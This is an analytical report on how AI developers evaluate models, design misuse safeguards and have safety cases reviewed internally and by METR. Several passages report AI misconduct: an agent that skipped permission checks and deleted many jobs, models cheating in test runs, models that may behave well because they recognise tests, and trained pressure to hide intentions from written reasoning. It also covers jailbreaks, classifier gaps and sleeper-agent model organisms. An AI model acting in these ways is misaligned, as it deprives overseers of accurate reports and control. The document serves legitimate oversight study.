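For OpenAI's flagship models, the six-monthly check matters less than the assessment before a change goes live. The company released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, began rolling out GPT-5.6 in June, and followed it with Astra in September, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were each the newest for only two or three months. OpenAI's rule that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do is a reason to repeat tests as tools improve, but the company does not specify how much room to leave for later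 gains.

### Does the mismatch matter?

Developers can argue that late changes to a model are usually small and tests of its strongest variant are conservative. Testing without refusals and counting the best score from any snapshot, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, guards against many mistakes. If a model's best score is 40 against a threshold of 80, a few more weeks of training probably won't bring it to the threshold.

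The argument is weaker near a threshold, where several small changes can together move a model past it. It also applies mainly to a model's abilities rather than its behaviour. Anthropic's corrections to Opus 4 substantially changed how the model behaved, so results from the early snapshot were a poor guide to the final model's behaviour. The strongest variant available to testers may also be weaker than some set-ups in use, especially those in which several models work together.

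In June, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, could find security flaws and parts of an exploit but could not carry out a complete cyberattack alone. In July, Sol and an even more capable unreleased model were among the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests. Sol was not working alone, and the stronger model may have done the hardest parts, so the breach is consistent with the June result. But it shows that a finding about one model may not hold for a group of models.

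### What would let a reader check

Readers need to know which version took each test, under what settings, and how the developer used the result. For Heron, the invented model from earlier, a useful disclosure might look like this:

| Version | Refusals | Tools and reasoning effort | Biology score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training checkpoint | On | No tools, standard effort | 58 | Early warning |
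| Nearly finished checkpoint | On | No tools, standard effort | 71 | Prompted closer study |
| Variant of that checkpoint | Off | Search, maximum effort | 78 | Determination |
| Release version | On | Search, standard effort | 74 | Check before launch |

A reader could see that nobody had tested the release version with refusals off and at maximum effort, the combination that would best reveal its ability. The developer would also need to list what it changed after the last test, including the system prompt and classifiers, and state which version external evaluators used and the dates they had access. After release, it could add a row whenever it repeated the tests.

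The Code already requires much of this in the Model Report, including a description of each version and a comparison of scores across versions and test settings. The AI Office can therefore check whether the tested model is the one released more easily than the public can, unless the developer puts the same details in its system card.

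## How does a developer show that its safeguards are good enough?

In a safeguards report, a developer argues that someone who wants to do serious harm with its model is very unlikely to get enough help from it. The developer describes whom it is worried about and how they could reach the model, lists the protections meant to stop them, and tests those protections. No set of tests covers every attack, so the developer also has to explain how it would notice a successful attack and fix the weakness in time. Its conclusion applies only to the routes it listed, and the test results may not apply to people who can reach the model some other way.

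Developers use several layers of protection because no single layer is perfect. In an invented example, a model refuses 80 per cent of dangerous requests, a classifier blocks 95 per cent of those the model would have answered, and later monitoring catches 70 per cent of the rest before they lead to harm. If the layers fail independently, the share of dangerous requests that gets past all three is:

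0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

In practice, the layers tend to fail on the same requests. A request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier, particularly if the developer trained both on similar examples. The developer therefore has to test the whole system as well as each layer.

### What Anthropic had to show

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria for its ASL-3 deployment safeguards:

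1. **Threat modelling:** make a compelling case that Anthropic has mapped the threats and the routes by which an attacker could misuse the deployed system to catastrophic effect.
2. **Defence in depth:** build a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones.
3. **Red-teaming:** show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to consistently get information that makes them much more dangerous than other available tools would.
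4. **Rapid remediation:** show that Anthropic will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully help an attacker.
5. **Monitoring:** specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still within the accepted range, and review it regularly.
6. **Trusted users:** decide who may have a version with weaker safeguards, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance.
7. **Third-party environments:** document how models running on a partner's systems will meet the other criteria.

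Because the red-teaming criterion includes the word "consistently", safeguards can be good enough even if a determined user occasionally gets a forbidden answer. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, so it has concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two steps, so a single conversation could help substantially. The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense for a beginner who needs help throughout, but less so for someone who already has most of the necessary skills.

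In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and published its first report on meeting that standard. The new deployment measures covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main layer of protection was a set of real-time classifiers trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless requests. To find jailbreaks that got through, Anthropic relied on a bug bounty, slower classifiers that reviewed conversations afterwards, and organisations that shared intelligence about threats. When it found a jailbreak, it could generate similar attacks and retrain the classifiers on them.

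These measures closely match the criteria on layers, repair and monitoring. For trusted users, Anthropic had planned in October 2024 to assess each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its work before adjusting the safeguards. This vetting was meant to compensate for the weaker protections. The approach is sound, but it only works if Anthropic knows everyone who has this kind of access.

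### Protecting the weights

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show separately that its security was good enough, because classifiers can't stop a thief who has the weights. Anthropic had to map out the threats to its weights, follow established security frameworks, plan audits, and cover third-party environments. In May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights and a rule that only authorised software could run on staff computers.

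Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that this limit can slow a theft considerably. If the weights occupied one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 116 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice.

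The standard does not cover every potential thief. On May 14, 2025, about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and declared that it had met the standard, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as insiders working for a state. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it removed a difficult class of attacker from the standard. The declaration is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's safeguards would stop a skilled, malicious employee.

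In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that neither it nor any other frontier developer can reliably stop state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, as rud.is notes. Anthropic lists ten security controls but redacts its caveats on six, without identifying which six. There are good reasons not to publish security weaknesses, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or affect the most important controls.

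### OpenAI's criteria and test results

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes three main kinds of protection against misuse, with examples of how to test them. The developer can make the model robust, so that malicious users can't draw on its dangerous ability. It can monitor use and stop malicious users before they do severe harm. Or it can give access only to people it has reason to trust. A Safeguards Report can combine these in different ways. Anthropic's seven criteria, as written, were more demanding because each one had to be met, whereas OpenAI left more to the Safety Advisory Group's judgement.

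OpenAI is more explicit about models that might work against their own safeguards. Its framework calls for a separate safeguards report on misalignment if a model has High ability in a tracked area and can carry out a long attack without human direction. If testers find that a model with High ability can deceive its overseers or sabotage their controls, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are sufficient despite that. For example, a classifier that stops human attackers would not be enough if the model could disable it.

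OpenAI published an early classifier result in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, before it had treated any model as High in biology. External red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours looking for unsafe conversations. OpenAI tested a monitor, a model that reasons about whether an answer is dangerous, on 309 of these conversations. The monitor missed four, for a recall of 98.7 per cent.

At a miss rate of 1.3 per cent, someone who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 48 per cent of the time. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that its test did not simulate people who changed their approach after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with them. The recall figure is therefore useful only together with evidence about how quickly OpenAI notices and bans such users.

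OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 shows how the layers can work together. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found several ways past the model's refusals, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting answers. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI said it was patching it. OpenAI added that anyone developing this jailbreak would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. Flagging and banning accounts is a reasonable defence against an attacker who has to develop the jailbreak on a monitored account, but a weaker one against someone who learns a finished jailbreak from another person.

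### Repair after release

A developer also has to fix classifiers that block too much. According to rud.is, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 but broader blocking classifiers. The case for Fable 5's general release therefore depends heavily on those classifiers. Users found that the classifiers blocked many harmless biology questions, and Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to allow more of them.

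Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but also blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests to catch 9 or 10 dangerous ones. If biologists frustrated by blocked requests press the developer to change this, it has a good reason to narrow what the classifier blocks, but it then needs to retest how many dangerous requests get through.

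Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it consulted internal and external experts and verified that the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99 per cent of the time or 85 per cent, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on the original safety argument. Recall figures from before and after the change would be much more informative.

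Whether a developer finds jailbreaks also depends on who does the testing. thezvi concludes from the August report that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. If so, when Anthropic's own testers find few or no new jailbreaks in a month, that is only modest evidence that its classifiers are secure. Anthropic aims to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

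Filters meant to save reviewers' time can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic uses one set of models to flag possibly dangerous behaviour when Claude is used inside the company, and a second stage to remove false alarms. thezvi reports that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also removed most of the genuine problems. A high detection rate for the first stage would therefore overstate how many genuine problems reach a human reviewer. Staff look at about 50 cases a week.

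### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in the coverage of its biology classifiers in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026. The company pays contractors to talk to its models and give feedback on their answers. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not check any of the traffic on the platforms used for this feedback.

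According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 contractors had access without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the attackers in Anthropic's scenario for existing chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

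The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking answers and the system from recording what they would have flagged. Nothing reached a reviewer, so Anthropic could look for misuse only by going back through the original conversations.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

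This is reassuring, but the evidence is weakest for red-teaming, where misuse would have been hardest to spot. A malicious red-teamer could ask dangerous questions as part of the job, and the transcript would look much like a colleague's. If staff drew their sample of 30 from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and found nothing wrong, as many as 34 or so of the 378 could still have involved misuse, at 95 per cent confidence. Reading the other 348 would have been modest work for a company of Anthropic's size, but a reviewer still might not have been able to tell a contractor's real motive from the text.

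The argument from short conversations is also limited, because a contractor could have asked for help many times across separate conversations. The figures imply an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person, and Anthropic would need to look at each person's whole history to rule out repeated requests for help. According to rud.is, Anthropic makes a similar point to justify keeping customer data for 30 days, which is that requests that look harmless individually can add up to a weapons project.

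The gap still existed when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Anthropic now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". In August it also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", but that change followed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and didn't correct the February rating.

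In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed another security failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or customer data. This quick response is good evidence for the part of a safety argument about fixing failures, though the contractors had already had access for several weeks.

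### Finding every route to the model

Anthropic's classifiers could have been extremely accurate throughout those eleven months without protecting the feedback platforms, because contractors on those platforms didn't need to get through them. In tests on Opus 4, the ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer to biology requests, but these tests only measured what happened when the safeguards were on. Anthropic also considered evidence about universal jailbreaks in its February report, but that evidence concerns how often people get through the classifiers.

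Even a small unprotected route can do a lot of damage to the argument. In the earlier invented example, 0.3 per cent of dangerous requests got past all three layers. Suppose that 2 per cent of dangerous requests arrive by a route with no classifier or monitoring, where the only protection is the model's 80 per cent refusal rate. The overall share that succeeds is then:

0.98 × 0.003 + 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent

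The risk has more than doubled. An attacker who knows about the unprotected route can send every request through it and succeed 20 per cent of the time, about 67 times the original rate. A developer therefore can't dismiss a gap just because little traffic passes through it.

Anthropic's seven criteria already covered this problem. Version 2.2 required other, equally strong controls for users with weaker safeguards, such as the contractors, and required Anthropic to map the routes to misuse. More criteria would probably not have helped unless someone had noticed that the feedback platforms were a route and checked which protections ran there.

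A simple count of flags might have revealed the gap. If the classifiers flagged just one harmless exchange in a million, 133 million exchanges should have produced about 133 flags. None at all would have been a strong sign that the classifiers or the logging had stopped working. But counting flags by platform only helps for platforms on the developer's list. A developer can build a more complete list by starting from the servers that run the model and comparing the number of exchanges they handle with the number that the classifiers screen. Any unexplained difference is a possible gap. The developer can also configure the servers to run a model without classifiers only if someone has approved a specific exemption with an expiry date.

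Anthropic has also found gaps in its monitoring of its own staff's AI use. rud.is describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

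In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low, but said that finding the classifier gap had made it think "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely. This is sensible, because one missed route is evidence that the method for finding routes is unreliable, even after that route is fixed. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, though Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that others would check for them.

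In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices, because the cyber incidents it had reported happened on outside organisations' systems.

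## Who looks for faults in the safety argument inside the company?

Anthropic could have tested its biology classifiers against attacks for years without discovering that they were switched off on the contractor platforms. To catch a mistake like this, someone has to examine the safety argument as well as the safeguards.

An internal adversarial reviewer takes the written case that the model is safe and tries to show that it fails, perhaps because it rests on a false premise, omits a threat, or concludes more than the evidence supports. This differs from red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do something dangerous or get past its safeguards.

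### The Nimrod safety case

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who wrote the official inquiry, traces the deeper causes to organisation and management, and to design flaws 30 years earlier.

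The Nimrod already had a safety case, which engineers had finished about 18 months before the fire. According to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote it, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but it "missed the key dangers". In a passage reproduced in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the inquiry blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

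Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the inquiry called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise. The engineers had to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, and they did little new analysis to look for gaps. An independent adviser didn't solve the problem, because neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked the "intelligent questions" the inquiry expected of them.

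Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They also cite Leveson (2011), who suggested that safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the Nimrod inquiry found a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The Nimrod safety case is evidence that a long, expensive document can reassure people when nobody has seriously tried to refute it. It is much weaker evidence against careful safety cases, because it was "riddled with errors".

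### How to attack a safety argument

Suppose the safeguards team for Heron, the invented model from earlier, concludes that a beginner couldn't use the released version to make a biological weapon. A reviewer would start by listing the claims behind this conclusion and asking what finding would overturn each one.

| Claim about Heron | What the reviewer checks | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
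| The classifiers screen every conversation | Whether the servers and the classifiers count the same number of conversations | A product or staff tool that bypasses the classifiers |
| The classifiers block nearly all dangerous requests | Whether the test requests resemble those of a patient attacker | A jailbreak that works on many topics |
| A beginner would need help repeatedly over several weeks | Whether the experts considered people who already have some of the skills | One answer that gets someone past the hardest step |
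| Staff ban suspicious users before they learn enough | How long earlier bans took | Bans that usually come after the useful answers |

It helps to ask, before test results are in, what evidence would overturn a claim, because people may explain away an unfavourable result once they have it. If the people making the claim can't think of any finding that would change their minds, favourable test results give it little support.

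The reviewer also has to check whether the conclusion follows from the claims. All four claims could be true without showing what a trained biologist could do with Heron. The safeguards team would need a separate argument about experts to conclude that the overall risk of biological misuse was low.

Several reasons for confidence can also depend on the same premise. Suppose a team gives three reasons for thinking a model is safe, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the team assumes the reasons are independent, it will calculate the chance that all three are wrong as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But if all three rely on the same monitoring data, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the data are worthless, the chance that all three fail is at least 5 per cent. A reviewer who notices the shared data can show that the risk is at least 50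 times what the team calculated.

### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team

Anthropic has a team that looks for faults in the capability and safeguards reports, and its feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader calls it a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards.

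The team also works with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Reviewers can use these models to test a safety argument. If the argument would apply equally well to a model that the team knows to be unsafe, it isn't good enough. In its "sleeper agents" work, for example, the team built models with hidden harmful behaviour that survived training meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Anyone who argued that a model must be safe because it had been through such training would have wrongly cleared these models.

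### The review of the pilot sabotage report

The team's best-documented review is of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4. The report, announced on October 28, 2025, was a practice version of the affirmative case that Anthropic expected to need for stronger models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in the report that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an external one by METR.

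Anthropic's researchers had originally hoped to make three largely independent arguments: the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, it didn't intend to, and staff would stop it if it tried. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* why this didn't work. Without monitoring, the model could already do simple kinds of harm. The researchers saw no sign of lasting hostile intentions but couldn't rule out rare lapses. And no frontier developer yet had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling argument based on monitoring.

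They instead identified nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, and argued from a few dozen smaller claims that the risk from each was low. Three general claims supported most of the pathway arguments, as Anthropic (2025) sets out in the report:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
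3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic used the first of these claims as a reason to believe the second, and supported both partly by pointing out that Opus 4 resembled earlier models. If Opus 4 had differed more from those models than the company thought, both claims would have been weaker. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to make clearer which evidence was critical to the conclusion.

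According to Bowman, the Stress-Testing Team had access to all the information the authors had. It checked the facts, independently analysed many of the results and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framings but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues report that both reviews endorsed the assessed level of risk, but questioned some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports.

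The authors largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting for consensus. That was reasonable for a pilot. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold, so its policy didn't require the report and no release depended on it. An unresolved objection to an important claim would matter much more in a required report.

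The work also led Anthropic to substantially revise its threat models and change how it trained models, partly to make their written reasoning a more faithful guide to what they were doing. Bowman says the exercise drew attention to a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, even though two or three of the pathway arguments depended on those permissions. He doesn't specify whether the authors or the reviewers found it. The problem became important only when someone worked out which safety claims relied on the permissions, and a test of the model alone would probably have missed it.

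The reviewers' agreement with the conclusion is reassuring, but it would be more so if they had seen only the finished report. The authors revised it over several rounds with both review teams, so the published version already addressed some of their criticism. The revisions improved the report but made it harder for readers to tell how much was wrong with the first draft.

### Later internal reviews

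The Stress-Testing Team also wrote a report on the evidence Anthropic used to formally rule out the higher autonomy threshold for Opus 4. Anthropic shared that report with METR but did not include it in the pilot report.

In February 2026, shortly after launching Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a similar report on the model, the *Sabotage Risk Report*. It gives the Stress-Testing Team a second task, commenting on whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a useful check because the team can read the redacted passages and object if Anthropic has removed a weakness in the argument along with its trade secrets. However, Anthropic wrote that reviewers "will be asked" for these comments, so at least part of the review was still to come. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the team did write a draft review of the report, which Anthropic shared with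 METR.

A reviewer can question what changes from one report to the next. The pilot report's nine pathways included leaks by the model that would sabotage Anthropic itself. Anthropic said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out, though also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. The Opus 4.6 report has eight numbered pathways, and leaks are no longer among them. There may be a good reason, since a report about catastrophe can sensibly leave out a remote contributor, but a reviewer should ask for it whenever a developer drops the threat with the weakest evidence against it.

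The reviewer should also check whether the argument from earlier models still holds. The Nimrod's engineers also relied on a good record, but Anthropic is more careful about when such a record counts as evidence. It says the argument depends on experience with an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs under close scrutiny. METR thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 in scale and training for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance.

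Anthropic continued to involve the team under version 3 of its policy. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. It again says it gave the team the redacted text. That access meant the team could find faults, but a reader would need the team's objections and the replies to them to judge how well the argument survived.

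### Comparable review at other developers

When Anthropic published its pilot, Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete affirmative case from another frontier developer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) mainly recommends what to do about a model. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines are closer to adversarial review, because the training team must respond to a report on possible flaws written by someone outside the team.

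Requiring a response is a strength because it should prevent the safety argument's writers from ignoring an objection, although they can still answer it badly. Google DeepMind's internal councils could test each claim in a safety argument, or they could accept the argument and discuss only which safeguards to add. Their job is to review the company's response to a model, which doesn't by itself require them to test the claims.

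### What colleagues may miss

Internal reviewers can question the people who built a system and read material that the company would never give an outsider. But they may share the assumptions of the people who wrote the safety argument. During the pilot, Anthropic's staff had misunderstandings about whether training might have discouraged the model from revealing harmful intentions in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that these became clear only when METR asked about them. An outsider who doesn't know what everyone at the company believes has to ask basic questions, and the answers sometimes reveal that those beliefs are wrong.

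Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relies partly on model-organism research, in which the company found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The Stress-Testing Team works in this field, so its members are well qualified to judge that evidence, but someone else should review any of it that they produced.

Whatever internal feedback the February 2026 Risk Report received did not correct the error about the contractor platforms. The gap also affected logging, so a reviewer who looked only at the monitoring records would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to ask where the records came from and which platforms they covered.

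Questions like this take a long time to answer. The pilot took about six months, and Bowman says that the authors spent most of the last several months gathering information. They had to talk to hundreds of people to find out who would notice a particular kind of misbehaviour, whom that person would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Anthropic sent the main draft to reviewers on August 20, 2025 and finalised the report 67 days later, on October 26. Some flagship models remain their developer's newest for about that long.

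Bowman expects later reports to go faster because they can build on the first, and he advises other developers to start very early. Reuse is sensible as long as reviewers check whether the old claims are still true of the new model, but they risk repeating the Nimrod engineers' mistake if they only check that the old text is still there. Reviewers could also start on the list of threats and assumptions before the final test results arrive, since most of the list doesn't depend on them.

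The Stress-Testing Team can't stop a release. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report, sees it as an advantage that Risk Reports can't block a release either. One argument is that authors may admit weaknesses more readily if doing so won't delay a product. But if the team finds a serious flaw after the model is in use, the company has already taken the risk. Even if the team objects before release, the chief executive and the RSO can disagree and sign anyway.

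## What do outside reviewers see, and what do their findings change?

Developers ask outsiders to examine either the model or the argument that it is safe. Outside testers run experiments on the model, as SecureBio did when it gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions. They can discover behaviour the developer missed, but may never learn what the developer concluded from the results. Outside reviewers read the developer's written case, ask for the evidence behind it, and judge whether the conclusion follows. They can show that an important conclusion depends on a survey of 16 people, but usually have to trust the developer's account of what those people said.

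Outside reviewers cannot stop a release at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, or at OpenAI, where the company's leadership does. Their findings change a decision only if they convince the people making it or put public pressure on them, so reviewers' influence depends heavily on what they can see and publish.

### METR's reviews of three Anthropic reports

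Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage and the section on automated research in a third report. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but it became more critical of the arguments.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
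| Review period | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | February 11 to March 4, 2026 | March 6 to April 27, 2026, with publication in May |
| Non-public material | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample data from alignment tests, evidence for ruling out a higher autonomy threshold | Unredacted report, draft internal review | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal review |
| Questions | A checklist of assumptions, five follow-up topics, one employee interview | More than two dozen | Discussion in a shared chat channel, including about the survey |
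| Verdict | Risk is low, and the reasoning is mostly clear | Risk is very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims are weak | Risk is very low, but the report does not adequately support that conclusion |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions on METR's list of issues | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed |

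For the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that it hadn't penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. If either was false, the test results would have been harder to trust.

To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and the company asked for volunteers. METR completed only one interview before it finished its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check. If one employee in ten knew something that contradicted the answers, a randomly chosen employee would have a 90 per cent chance of not knowing it. With ten randomly chosen employees, the chance that none of them knew it would be about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

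METR's questions exposed misunderstandings about training among Anthropic staff. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway.

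METR's main remaining disagreement was about the same problem. It thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals, or recognise that it was in a test, without writing any reasoning about either. Reasoning that showed no sign of them would then be less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR considered this unlikely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

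METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between its models, although Anthropic explained how it had made them. The estimates were relevant to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 resembled earlier models. METR could check the redactions more thoroughly because, according to the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), it had access to all the redacted text. It judged the redactions reasonable.

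METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report raised two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might behave well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. The second was that Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour METR knew of from several sources. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though METR's set-ups and checks for the two models differed. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

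METR's other objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey, which METR examined more closely in its next review. METR (2026) also said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

Anthropic settled some of METR's concerns in private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. Staff did a basic check and found that the unscanned tasks looked no worse than the rest, and METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

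Anthropic also told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have missed both exchanges.

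METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 per cent of activity in Claude Code, its coding tool, instead of 10 per cent. Anthropic later extended its monitoring, which is consistent with this advice, but the company had also had several security incidents by then, so the advice may not have been the reason.

### The review of the automated-research argument

METR's most critical review was *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher. Most of the automated tests for this had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

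Three of the 16 participants initially thought that Opus 4.6 could probably do the job within three months if it had better tools, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

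METR raised nine objections in its original review and kept seven of them in an updated version:

| Objection | Severity | Kept in the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, such as weapons, without arguing for this explicitly | Significant | Yes |
| AI could dramatically speed up AI progress before it fully automates research | Significant | Yes |
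| The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent" | Significant | Yes |
| People judge AI's effect on their own work poorly, and find it especially hard to judge the limits of a model they have barely used | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic counted an employee who never directly answered the question as saying no | Significant | No |
| Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, who may have felt pressure to change them | Minor | Yes |
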